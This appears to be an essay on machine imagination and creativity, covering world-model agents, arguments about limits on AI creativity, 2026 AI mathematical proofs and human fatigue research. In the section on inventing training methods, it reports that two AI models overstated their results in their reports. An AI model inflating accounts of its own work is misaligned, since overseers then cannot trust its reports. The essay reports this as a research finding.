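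GPT-5's score depended heavily on how much reasoning it could write out before answering. When the researchers had o3 generate an image at each step, its score fell to 2.77, perhaps because image generators often make mistakes when they combine shapes. People with more vivid imagery did no better than those with less vivid imagery, and the one person who reported no imagery had the fifth-highest score of the hundred participants.

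The conditions favoured the models in one respect, because they could look back over the steps they had written, while people could replay the recordings but had to keep the shape in their heads. A person with a pencil would probably have done much better. The test therefore supports the claim that models can solve such puzzles more than it supports the claim that they have a stronger imagination than people. It also doesn't show how the models solve the puzzles. McCarty and Morales think the models probably relied on language, but allow that the models may have represented the spatial relations between the parts without forming anything like a picture.

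Success at these puzzles does not carry over to real pictures. A model may work out what a rotated D and a J would look like together and still do far worse than people on the visual problems in *An Exam for Active Observers*.

### Learning inside a simulated world

Some machines learn mainly by simulation. This was easier for AlphaGo Zero because it had the rules of Go, so it could always compute the position a move would lead to. An agent that isn't given such rules has to learn to predict what its actions will do. The learned predictor is called a world model, and the agent can use it to try out actions without taking them.

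Danijar Hafner and colleagues have built a series of agents called Dreamer that work this way. Their paper *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, published in *Nature* in 2025, describes the third version, which learns by repeating five steps:

1. Encode. A network compresses what the agent currently observes into a short list of numbers, called a state.
2. Predict. The world model takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and any reward. Training adjusts its weights by comparing its predictions with what really happened.
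3. Roll forward. Starting from a situation that the agent has been in, the program chooses an action, predicts the next state, chooses another action from there, and so on for 15 steps. None of this happens in the real environment.
4. Score. The program adds up the predicted rewards. A further network, the critic, estimates how much reward would come after the last step.
5. Update. Training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. The agent then acts in the real environment, which provides new experience for the world model.

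Suppose that an agent in a forest tries out two futures of three steps each. In one it cuts down a tree, and the world model predicts rewards of 0, 0 and 1, with nothing further to come. In the other it walks towards a cave and gets no reward on the way, but the critic estimates that being at the cave is worth 2. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value to 90 percent, the scores are:

tree: 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.9² × 1 = 0.81

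cave: 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.9² × 0 + 0.9³ × 2 ≈ 1.46

Training therefore makes walking to the cave more likely, though the agent has not moved and the simulation ended before any reward arrived.

Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer on Minecraft, a video game set in a world of blocks. To get a diamond, a player has to collect wood, make a wooden pickaxe, use it to dig stone for a stone pickaxe, find and smelt iron for an iron one, and then dig deep underground. The game generates a new world each time, so the agent can't memorise a route. Fifteen steps last less than a second in Minecraft, so Dreamer never simulates the whole journey. It relies on the critic to assign a high value to having an iron pickaxe.

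Later in 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* introduced a successor, Dreamer 4, which learned its world model from recordings of people playing. It practised entirely inside that model and played the real game only when the researchers tested it.

| | Dreamer (third version) | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings of human play | None | About 2,500 hours |
| Practice in the real game | 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play | None |
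| Input | A small image, plus its inventory and health | The screen image |
| Controls | A short list of actions, including ready-made ones for crafting | Mouse and keyboard |
| Diamonds | Found in every training run, but only in a small share of games | Found in 0.7 percent of hour-long games |

The researchers also helped the third version in other ways. In each game, they rewarded it the first time it reached each of 12 milestones on the way to a diamond. They also made blocks break faster, because an agent that starts by pressing keys at random rarely holds one down long enough to break anything. But they didn't give it the rules of the game or show it how to play.

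Neither agent outperforms a good human player, who can usually find a diamond in well under an hour. These results show that practice in a simulation can improve a machine's play in the real game. Dreamer 4 did better after practising in its world model than when it only imitated the recordings, and the improvement could not have come from the game itself.

A world model can also be wrong, and an agent may then learn a trick that works only in the simulation. The third version of Dreamer keeps checking its model against the game, but Dreamer 4 could not do that during training. People have a similar problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that our intuitive sense of physics is biased, so imagining how objects will move can mislead us.

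### Simulation without experience

Hafner and colleagues call Dreamer's simulated futures imagination, but the label doesn't establish that Dreamer imagines anything. A weather service's computer simulates tomorrow's storm, and few people would say it imagines the storm. Critics say the computer lacks conscious experience.

In *The Impossibility of Artificial Imagination*, Trinh argues that imagining takes a consciousness that can see beyond itself. Trinh also says that a robot which learns from experience cannot take an action it has not experienced before, and so remains trapped in the present. Dreamer is a counterexample to this second claim, about what a machine can do, because it evaluates sequences of actions it has never taken and changes its behaviour because of where they would lead.

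Nadin (2018), in *Machine intelligence*, makes a related distinction between artificial things, which react, and living things, which anticipate. Nadin considers it misleading to describe forecasting as anticipation. But if no prediction counts as anticipation, however good it is, a machine could lack anticipation and still predict better than people do.

The remaining claim, about experience itself, affects the four senses of imagination differently. It is right about felt images, because a system that experiences nothing cannot have one. Whether a machine could have experiences, and whether it would need to be alive to have them, are further questions. But Nanay argues in *Unconscious Mental Imagery* that mental imagery need not be conscious, partly because most experiments on it don't take the subject's experience into account. On that view, a machine might have images that it doesn't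 feel.

The objection is weak when applied to supposing. A proof may start from the assumption that the square root of 2 is a fraction and end in a contradiction, and its soundness does not depend on what it felt like to suppose this. Some philosophers would reply that supposing is not imagining, but in that case finding such a proof may not require imagination.

Whether simulation requires experience depends on what is being simulated. A simulation that gets the size of a couch and the shape of the stairs right can correctly predict whether the couch will fit, even if nobody experiences the simulation. Simulating another person's experience is a harder case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes between imagining from the outside that one is Napoleon, which only requires a scenario in which one is Napoleon, and imagining it from the inside, which means taking up Napoleon's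 point of view.

A nurse may imagine a patient's fear by feeling something like it. A machine that feels nothing cannot do that, but it may still use what it has learned about other patients to predict what this one will say or do. Researchers could compare its predictions with the nurse's to find out whether the lack of feeling makes the machine less accurate.

The objection matters for new ideas only if good ideas have to come from feeling. People can check whether they do by looking at the ideas machines produce.

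## Original work by machines: claimed limits and results

Judging whether machines have creative ideas requires a definition of creativity. Psychologists usually follow Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger, who wrote in 2012 that a creative product must be both original and effective. A random string of letters is original but useless, while answering 56 to 7 × 8 is effective but not original.

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden called an idea P-creative (P for psychological) if it is new to the person who has it, and H-creative (H for historical) if nobody has had it before. A child who notices that adding up the odd numbers in order always gives a square (1 + 3 = 4, 1 + 3 + 5 = 9) has had a P-creative idea, though the ancient Greeks already knew this. *Creative Priming* (2026), a study of how to make language models more original, uses P-creativity as its standard because it is nearly impossible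 to check that nobody has had an idea before. The main exceptions are solutions to problems that experts know to be unsolved, such as open conjectures in mathematics.

Boden also described three ways of being creative. The first is to combine familiar ideas, as a poet does in comparing a heart to a clock. The second is to explore what existing rules allow, as AlphaGo did with move 37. The third is to transform the rules, as composers did when they stopped writing in keys. A new combination can also change a whole field, although people often reserve the word "genius" for the third way.

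### Cropley's limit

In November 2025 David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation at the University of South Australia, published what is probably the most precise argument that language models cannot be very creative. Dolan (2025), in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, describes how it works:

1. A product's creativity is its effectiveness multiplied by its novelty, with each scored from 0 to 1.
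2. A language model writes by choosing likely words. A likely word is effective because it fits, like "mat" after "The cat sat on the".
3. An unlikely continuation, such as "growling cloud", is novel but probably makes no sense. The more effective a word is, the less novel it must be, so a word with effectiveness x has novelty 1 − x.
4. The model's creativity is therefore x(1 − x), which is never more than 0.25.

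The algebra in step 4 is correct. A word with an effectiveness of 0.9 scores 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and so does a word with an effectiveness of 0.1. The formula is the same as 0.25 − (x − 0.5)², and since a square is never negative, the score peaks at 0.25 when x is 0.5.

Cropley then compared this limit with a scale psychologists use for people, which runs from a learner's private insights to the work of legendary figures. He placed 0.25 at the boundary between everyday amateur work and professional work. In a 2025 press release from the University of South Australia, he said that language models "can never reach professional or expert standards under current design principles".

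The problem is mostly in step 3. If novelty is defined as one minus effectiveness, nothing can score highly on both. A great novelist judged by this rule could not score more than 0.25 either. Cropley does not apply the rule to people, so a human masterpiece might score 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The machine's 0.25 and the novelist's 0.81 are therefore on different scales, and comparing them does not show who writes better. Dolan notes that the rule simplifies more complex ideas from information theory.

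Step 2 is also doubtful. A word's probability measures how well it fits what usually comes next, which may not be what the writer needs. Many people think Sydney is the capital of Australia, so a model that had only learned to imitate them might give "Sydney" a high probability, even though the capital is Canberra. A punchline often works because the audience didn't expect it.

Originality and usefulness do conflict, but less strictly than under Cropley's rule. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.49 between the rated originality and usefulness of answers to a standard test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects. A correlation of −1 would mean exact opposition. Squaring −0.49 gives 0.24, so differences in originality account for only about a quarter of the variation in usefulness, and many answers could still be both original and useful.

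Engineers can make a model pick unlikely words more often by raising a setting called temperature. Raising it from 1 to 2 takes the square root of the odds between two words, so a word that was nine times as likely as another becomes only three times as likely. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that raising the temperature increases creativity but reduces factual accuracy, with each gain in one causing a proportional loss in the other. That is plausible for any single model, since a higher temperature adds no knowledge. But the argument holds the model's capacity fixed, so it does not rule out a better model that is both more accurate and more creative.

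### From one word to a whole text

Cropley's argument is about single words, but people judge whole stories and proofs. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* gives the standard formula for a text's probability. It is the probability of the first word, times the probability of the second word given the first, and so on to the end. (Models actually use tokens, but words will do here.)

Suppose a model writes a 200-word letter to a landlord, and each word had a probability of 0.9. The probability of the whole letter is 0.9 to the power of 200, or about 7 in 10 billion, so nobody could have predicted the whole letter, even though each word was easy to predict.

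If probability measures effectiveness, as in step 2, this letter is almost completely ineffective, even if it gets the boiler fixed. If novelty is one minus effectiveness, as in step 3, the letter is also almost perfectly novel, even if it is dull. Neither result is believable, so the formula cannot be right for whole texts. This shows only that a text can be original without containing unlikely words. For example, a new proof may consist entirely of ordinary mathematical sentences, each a natural step from the last. It doesn't show that models are original, because dull texts are improbable too.

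Cropley also assumes that the model writes its answer in one pass, taking the most likely word each time or making a simple random choice. Many systems instead make many attempts and keep the good ones, so they can deliver a good answer that is very unlikely on any one attempt. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a proof each time it tries, its chance of finding at least one in 5,000 independent attempts is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent.

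This works only if there is a way to recognize a good answer. Mathematicians can use Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, a small piece of code called the kernel uses basic logical axioms to make sure that the argument has no gaps. A language model works statistically and can produce a bad proof, but the kernel accepts only steps that follow logically.

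Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collects unsolved problems whose answers an ordinary program can test, without a proof checker. In one, the task is to find a polynomial with a certain property. A computer can quickly tell whether a given polynomial has the property, but no known technique can find one, even with a very large search. The program can therefore reject wrong answers, but the model still has to come up with candidates worth checking.

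Fiction has no such checker. A system can generate a thousand short stories, but choosing the best takes good taste, and a program that scores stories may rate conventional ones higher. *Assistance Not Usurpation* argues that training models to produce answers people prefer already pushes them towards conventional output. Cropley's pessimism is therefore easier to defend for novels than for proofs, though his formula does not distinguish between them.

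### What creativity tests measure

Researchers have also given language models creativity tests designed for people. One of these, the Divergent Association Task, asks for ten words as different from each other as possible. University of Toronto Mississauga's *Is that AI platform more creative than you?* gives "galaxy", "velvet" and "hurricane" as words a highly creative person might choose, and "cat", "dog" and "hamster" as more typical ones. The Debrief's *AI can match average human creativity but we still hold the edge* explains that a program scores the list by placing each word in a many-dimensional space, where distance represents difference in meaning.

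Jay Olson, the psychologist who developed the task, and his colleagues used it to compare language models with a large sample of people. The University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most* reports that models such as GPT-4, released in 2023, scored higher than the average person but well below highly creative people.

A model's score is hard to interpret because a program that picked ten words at random from a dictionary could also do well. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) found that the task could not reliably distinguish creativity from such randomness, and that models could also benefit if they had already learned what it rewards. The paper's replacement task gives credit for novelty only if the words are also appropriate. On that task, larger models tended to give more appropriate but less novel answers than smaller ones.

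Beautiful Minds' *Why AI Can't Be Creative Yet* describes a follow-up study of children who had taken the psychologist E. Paul Torrance's creativity tests. Their scores explained just under half of the variation in their creative achievement as adults, more than three times as much as IQ did. The same may not hold for machines. *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026) found that the ten-word task was the best of several word tests at predicting how creatively a model writes, but that none of them predicted how varied its output would be.

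Machines did worse in a test of individual answers. University of Essex's *Study shows AI creativity may have peaked* (2025) reports that language models again beat the average person, but only 0.28 percent of their answers reached the level of the top 10 percent of people. GPT-4 had got worse over time, while a preview of GPT-4.5, from early 2025, did best. If attempts were independent, a model that gave 1,000 answers might produce two or three that good, though someone would have to pick them out.

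But a model's answers may be much alike. Neuroscience News describes a study in the journal *PNAS Nexus* that tested models in the Gemini, GPT and Llama families. A single answer often scored higher than the average person's, but the models kept giving the same ideas when researchers asked again. Raising the temperature made the answers more varied but soon turned them into gibberish. The repetition is easy to miss for someone who sees only one answer, such as a novelist who asks a chatbot for a plot, but an editor who receives fifty novels written with the same chatbot may notice it.

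These studies disagree on whether machines have an advantage over ordinary people. PsyPost's *Despite the hype, generative AI hasn't outshined humans in creative idea generation* describes an analysis that combined earlier studies, some of which had found an advantage for the machines, though it might not survive closer scrutiny. There is stronger evidence that the best people outperformed these models, at least on such tests. However, the Toronto and Essex results concern models from 2023 to early 2025, and newer models have had much more success with problems that the best people could not solve.

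### Mathematical results in 2026

A correct solution to a famous open problem is almost certainly H-creative, because experts would know if anybody had found one before. Mathematicians can also check whether it is correct, so both parts of the standard definition can be judged without anyone rating how creative the solution seems.

On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample to a conjecture that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946. Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart among a given number of points on a flat surface. The corners of a square with sides of one unit give four such pairs. Sliding them into a diamond made of two equilateral triangles gives five, which is the most that four points allow. Erdős conjectured that for large numbers of points, the maximum grows only slightly faster than the number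 of points. The model found arrangements with more pairs than the conjecture allows. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes the problem as simple to explain and mathematically deep.

People supplied the problem and checked the answer, but the model found the construction. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) cites it as an example of AI making a significant contribution to research autonomously. According to Aaronson (2026), the machine's result also directly inspired a counterexample, in the real numbers, to a 1970s conjecture by Erdős and Endre Szemerédi, though people did almost all the work of constructing it. Erdős and Szemerédi had conjectured that if you take a large set of numbers and form all the sums and all the products of pairs, at least one of those lists must be nearly as long as possible. For the set 1, 2, 3, there are five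 different sums and six different products.

The next famous conjecture to be disproved was the Jacobian conjecture, in July. It concerns polynomial maps, formulas that turn one list of numbers into another. The conjecture says that if such a map stretches space by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. A counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable shows that this is false in three or more dimensions. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

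In August OpenAI published ten more results, including new limits on how densely spheres can pack in many dimensions. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding all ten solutions at about $2,000. People then worked with the model to turn its arguments into papers. OpenAI had also tried other major problems without success, according to thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

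On October 6, OpenAI released 722 papers in 372 groups of related results. The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that nearly all of them came from a single agent answering a single prompt. People chose about 4,000 problems and wrote the prompt, which told the model to solve the problem even if it was open. The average solution took as much computing as three hours of work by OpenAI's public models.

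One of these results was a faster way to multiply matrices, the tables of numbers that AI models spend most of their computing time multiplying. With the method taught in schools, doubling the width and height of the tables multiplies the work by 2³, or eight. The previous best method lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.37, so doubling the size multiplied the work by about 5.2. The new method lowers the exponent to 2.25, so doubling the size multiplies the work by about 4.8. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi (2026) quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz comparing this improvement to Bob Beamon's record long jump. The method isn't yet useful in practice because it would save time only on impractically large tables.

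The model solved roughly 9 percent of the problems it tried. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not say which problems the model failed to solve, so outsiders cannot tell what kind was too hard. Only 127 of the solutions came with machine-checked code at first, and OpenAI withdrew three papers. But experts had worked on many of these problems for decades, so even 9 percent is far better than anyone had managed before.

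Some of the solutions may have been easier to find than people had assumed. Scientific American describes one AI proof that combined methods people had already tried and got a little more out of them. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland thinks people spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard. This may explain why people missed some proofs, but it does not make the proofs less original. Human mathematicians routinely combine familiar ideas, and Boden counts this as one of three kinds of creativity.

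### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous result came on November 20, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. He published 17 million lines of Lean code, and two independent groups confirmed the next day that the proof was correct. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is about how prime numbers are distributed. It implies that the error in a standard estimate of how many primes there are below any number x never grows much faster than the square root of x.

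*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes Alpöge's account of what he and Claude each contributed. Alpöge said he had the idea of combining two approaches that worked in a simpler setting, and he guided Claude to the right situation in which to try them. Near the end, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced" him.

The proof builds on a 1969 argument by Sergei Stepanov for a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers, so Alpöge found a substitute in a chain of mathematical transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* adds that Alpöge was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out, and that he warned his description of them might make no sense.

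This is good evidence against the view that a machine contributes only what its user already knows how to do. It is weaker evidence that Claude outperforms mathematicians when working alone, because Claude had help from a very good one. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* (2026) reports that many mathematicians see the proof as a preview of "centaur science", in which people and machines discover things that neither could discover alone. A person may also have come close to a proof without any AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that mathematicians are still checking a draft of about 900 pages by Alessandro Maria Masullo.

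It is harder to say whether the proof contains new concepts. In March, Tao had said that mathematicians prize problems like this one partly because they are "pretty sure" that solving them will take a new type of mathematics or a connection between areas nobody has linked before. If they were right, the proof must be a major piece of creative work, though the credit may not all belong to Claude. But the experts had misjudged how hard the problem was for AI. Five weeks before the announcement, Tao had suggested 2050 as a possible date for a proof.

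Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) gives the views of other mathematicians. Jonathan Keating had found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis, but at first glance he thought the new proof used "completely different ingredients". James Maynard said it was too early to tell how much of it was a conceptual breakthrough and how much used existing techniques. This distinction matters to mathematicians because they also build theories, which make new questions possible. For example, nobody could subtract three from two until someone developed the concept of negative numbers.

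They should find out sooner than the first reports suggested. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge was joking when he said that a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages. Other Anthropic researchers used Claude to shorten the code to about 76,000 lines within a week. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, has also written a 265-page account of the ideas with help from several models, though it is still incomplete.

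The University of South Australia had published Cropley's statement exactly a year before the two groups confirmed the proof. In it, he said that expert-level creativity would require a new architecture that could generate ideas not tied to past statistical patterns. Claude is still a language model. Cropley's argument was about how language models choose words, and they choose the words of a proof in the same way, so it applies to mathematics even if he meant playwrights and songwriters. The mathematics does not show that machines can match the best playwrights and songwriters.

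### Inventing methods and judging ideas

Machines have done less well at some other kinds of research. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October 2026, Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one people had recently developed. The models had not seen the human method and could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the improvement the human method gave, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both overstated their results in their reports. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their scores are weaker evidence of an ability to invent.

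Models are also weak at judging other people's ideas. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026), gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts 60 percent of the time, while the researchers estimated that people would agree with the experts 77 percent of the time. Random guessing would average 50 percent and reach 60 percent about once in 25 tries. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored close to chance and one below it.

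These results are compatible with those in mathematics. A mathematician can check a proof as soon as it exists, but a research proposal may take months to test, and experts often disagree about which one to fund. Models also get much less practice at proposing research, because training requires a score and nobody has a quick, reliable way to score a research idea. The lack of a score cannot be the whole explanation, because Epoch AI's task had a measurable result. Each experiment also takes time and money, which limits how many ideas a model can try and makes it more important to choose well between them.

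The evidence is that machines can do original work, but much better in some fields than in others. There is some truth in the view that they lack a kind of imagination that research needs, but people who hold it usually go further and say that machines cannot do original work at all. No one has shown that the models failed at these tasks because they have no feelings. A lack of practice, information or good ways to check their own work would explain the failures at least as well.

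### Does creativity need a reason?

Some people think that an original and effective product is creative only if there is an intention or experience behind it. The *PNAS Nexus* study argued that models may never be as creative as people because they have no bodies, intentions or personal experiences. In Live Science's *Will AI ever be more creative than humans?*, the publisher Alesha Brown says that no language model has a childhood trauma or a moral conflict and then decides to write a book that could end its relationships. She thinks this willingness to take risks for an idea is a large part of what we mean by creativity. She describes her argument as one about agency and depth, and does not claim it proves that AI can never match us.

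Defining creativity to require intention would not support premise 5, because the unit distance counterexample would still be new and correct. To support the premise, someone would have to show that work produced without intention is worse.

The choice of questions may be the best case for such a limit. People chose all 4,000 problems in OpenAI's October release. In CNA's *From solving to 'digesting'* (2026), the mathematician David Manderscheid gives the example of compressed sensing, which lets an MRI machine make a sharp image from far fewer measurements. This didn't seem possible at first, so someone had to think to ask whether it was before anyone could give the problem to a machine. Manderscheid believes current AI would not have known how to ask the right questions.

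Machines sometimes find things that nobody asked for. In August, before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Claude failed to resolve the hypothesis but produced a different result about the Riemann zeta function, which Anthropic calls an "unintended byproduct". This is relevant to Lovelace's objection, since nobody had ordered the machine to find that result. But it came from work on a question that people had chosen, so it doesn't show that Claude can choose good questions for itself.

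Other critics say that a machine's proof misses the point of mathematics. The Week's *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* quotes the mathematician Eugenia Cheng, who compares such a proof to flying a helicopter to the top of Everest. That would be a great achievement in helicopter technology, she says, but would have nothing to do with mountaineering. The comparison is fair if mathematicians mainly want to understand why a theorem is true. Someone who only needs to know whether it is true, perhaps because a computer program relies on it, has less reason to care how it was proved.

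In some kinds of writing, the author's experience is part of what readers want. People read a soldier's memoir to learn what the war was like for someone who fought in it. A machine could write the same sentences, or perhaps more graceful ones, but they would be false as a memoir.

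## Fatigue and stress in people and in machines

Premise 3 of the popular argument is that a computer feels no stress or fatigue, which people treat as both an advantage and a defect. Deciding which it is requires evidence about how fatigue and stress affect people's work, and about whether machines have anything similar.

Fatigue is a decline in performance, or in willingness to continue, caused by prolonged work. Stress is the physical and mental response to demands that threaten to exceed a person's resources. Arousal is how alert and activated the body and brain are, and motivation is how much a person wants to do the task. A football fan whose team is about to win the cup is highly aroused but not stressed. A nurse at the end of a night shift may be exhausted but still highly motivated to get the last dose right.

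### Watching for something rare

The best-established effect of continued work is on attention. In 1943 the British Air Force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. Mackworth had people watch a pointer that moved round a blank clock face one step each second. They had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps, which happened only 12 times in each half-hour. People missed about 15 percent of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than 25 percent in each of the next three. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes that even highly motivated people could not keep up their attention for two hours without mistakes.

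Psychologists call the decline in attention during a long task the vigilance decrement. It usually appears within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of the decline occurring in the first 15, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*. It appears sooner when the task is harder.

A watcher who misses more signals may have become worse at telling them from non-signals, or more reluctant to report anything doubtful. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes how researchers have used this distinction since the 1960s. An airport screener who starts to miss knives but also stops raising false alarms has probably become more reluctant to report. If the false alarms continue at the same rate, the screener's ability to spot knives has declined.

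Motivation also affects performance. In one version of the clock test, Mackworth telephoned people halfway through and asked them to do better. Their performance recovered for a while, so they cannot simply have run out of mental energy. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the decrement one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but say that explaining it remains a central problem after more than 75 years of research.

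A program that checks a radar signal for double jumps applies the same test from start to finish. The test may be poor, and it may start to fail if the signal changes, but running for two hours does not make it worse. For this sort of work, premise 3 describes a clear advantage.

### Judges, doctors and nurses

Most skilled work is more varied than watching a pointer. Researchers have looked for a similar decline in people who make one difficult decision after another. They call it decision fatigue, which *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners’ Prescribing Decisions* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2024) defines as a gradual shift towards decisions that take less mental effort.

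The most famous evidence comes from Israeli parole hearings. In 2011 Shai Danziger and colleagues published an analysis of 1,112 rulings by eight experienced judges. At the start of a session, the judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65 percent of the time. The rate fell to almost zero by the end of the session and returned to about 65 percent after a food break. Danziger and colleagues suggested that tired judges fall back on the easiest decision, leaving the prisoner where he is.

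Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer, who win less often, tended to come last before a break. Andreas Glöckner pointed out in 2016 that favourable rulings took longer, so a judge who avoided starting a long case just before lunch would produce part of the same pattern without being tired. The effect is also suspiciously large, with the share of favourable rulings falling from 65 percent to zero in a couple of hours. If hunger or tiredness usually affected people this much, we would probably notice it without statistics.

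Studies of medicine have found similar patterns. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* cites one study in which doctors became more likely to prescribe antibiotics as their shift went on, and another in which opioid prescriptions for back pain rose by the end of the day. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* includes an analysis of 605,835 earnings forecasts by financial analysts, who became less accurate when they issued many in one day. But evening patients may differ from morning patients, and a researcher who looks at enough outcomes can usually find one that changes over the day.

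Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues avoided both problems in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (2025). They studied nurses who answer a Swedish medical advice line and rate how urgently each caller needs to be seen, from 0 (wait) to 4 (immediately). They fixed their predictions and methods before getting access to the data, which covered 231,076 calls to 174 nurses.

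The main comparison used 9,648 calls from the early afternoon, when morning and afternoon shifts overlap. By then, nurses on the morning shift had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked for just over half an hour and taken about four. Calls went to whoever was free, so both groups had the same mix of patients. The researchers predicted that tired nurses would more often give their usual rating for that kind of complaint, and that they would be more cautious and rate calls as more urgent.

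Neither happened to any important extent. The tired nurses' ratings were 0.07 points higher on the five-point scale, or 0.05 standard deviations, and their odds of choosing their usual rating were 7 percent higher. Both differences could be due to chance. A second comparison, between calls just before and just after a break, found small differences in the opposite direction. In all four tests, the data were more than 22 times as likely if fatigue had no effect as if it had the predicted effect.

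In the same records, nurses gave the highest rating to 14.8 percent of calls at around eight in the morning and 21.1 percent at around midnight. Andersson and colleagues think this is probably because different patients call at different times, though a researcher could easily have attributed it to decision fatigue.

The nurse study did not measure how tired the nurses felt or whether their ratings were correct, and the nurses had software to guide them. It also does not show that people can work indefinitely. In a 1997 experiment by Drew Dawson and Kathryn Reid, people who had been awake for 17 hours did as badly on a test of hand-eye coordination as people with a blood alcohol level of 0.05 percent, the legal limit for driving in many countries. But the nurse study is good evidence that an ordinary shift does not noticeably change skilled decisions of this kind. A machine that replaced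 these nurses would be available at four in the morning, but we could not expect it to outperform them just because they had been working since seven.

### Performing under pressure

Popular accounts of stress usually show an upside-down U, in which people perform badly when half asleep, best when moderately aroused, and badly again when they panic. The curve is named after Robert Yerkes and John Dodson, who published an experiment on mice in 1908. The mice had to learn to enter a white box instead of a black one, and they received an electric shock if they chose wrongly.

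When the boxes were easy to tell apart, stronger shocks made the mice learn faster, with no upside-down U. A moderate shock worked best only when the boxes were hard to tell apart. *The Temporal Dynamics Model of Emotional Memory Processing* traces the simplified version to a diagram that the psychologist Donald Hebb published in the 1950s, which left out task difficulty. *A review of music performance anxiety in the lens of stress models* makes the same criticism, since nerves may do much less harm when a musician plays a simple or well-learned piece. The upside-down U is still widely used. *A Multiple-Well Framework for Human Perceptual Decision-Making* reports broad agreement that people do best at an intermediate level of arousal, but notes that researchers still debate the exact shape of the curve.

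Dan Ariely and colleagues found that the effect of a larger bonus on people similarly depends on the task. In an experiment published in 2009, 24 students did two tasks, once for a bonus of up to $30 and once for up to $300. When the task was to press two keys alternately as fast as possible, the larger bonus raised students' earnings from about 40 percent of the maximum to 78 percent. When it was to find numbers in a grid that added up to 10, the larger bonus lowered their earnings from about 63 percent to 43 percent. The sample was small, but the result makes sense, since trying harder speeds up key presses but doesn't make a sum easier to see.

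Psychologists say people choke when pressure makes them perform worse than they can. Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr tested this in 2005 with clock arithmetic, which Nanda and colleagues later trained a neural network to do. Beilock and Carr filmed students and told them that money and a partner's reward depended on their score. Pressure hurt only the students with the best working memory, and only on the hardest problems. Their explanation was that worrying takes up working memory, so students who normally relied on having plenty of it lost their advantage, while the others were already using simpler methods.

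Choking is harder to measure outside the laboratory. In 2010, Jose Apesteguia and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta reported that the team that kicked first won 60.5 percent of 129 football penalty shootouts, perhaps because the other team was usually trying to catch up. Two years later, Martin Kocher and colleagues looked at 540 shootouts and found that the team that kicked first won about 53 percent, which is compatible with chance.

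### Kasparov against Deep Blue

The 1997 chess match between Garry Kasparov and IBM's Deep Blue is the best-known contest in which only one side could feel pressure. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version of the computer 4–2 in 1996. The rematch, played in New York in May 1997, had six games, with a point for a win and half a point for a draw.

| Game | Result | Score (Kasparov–Deep Blue) |
|---|---|---|
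| 1 | Kasparov won | 1–0 |
| 2 | Deep Blue won when Kasparov resigned | 1–1 |
| 3 | Draw | 1.5–1.5 |
| 4 | Draw | 2–2 |
| 5 | Draw | 2.5–2.5 |
| 6 | Deep Blue won in 19 moves | 2.5–3.5 |

Near the end of the first game, Deep Blue made a pointless move with a rook. Murray Campbell, one of its engineers, later told the statistician Nate Silver that a bug had made it choose the move at random. Kasparov's team looked for a reason and concluded that the machine must have calculated very far ahead.

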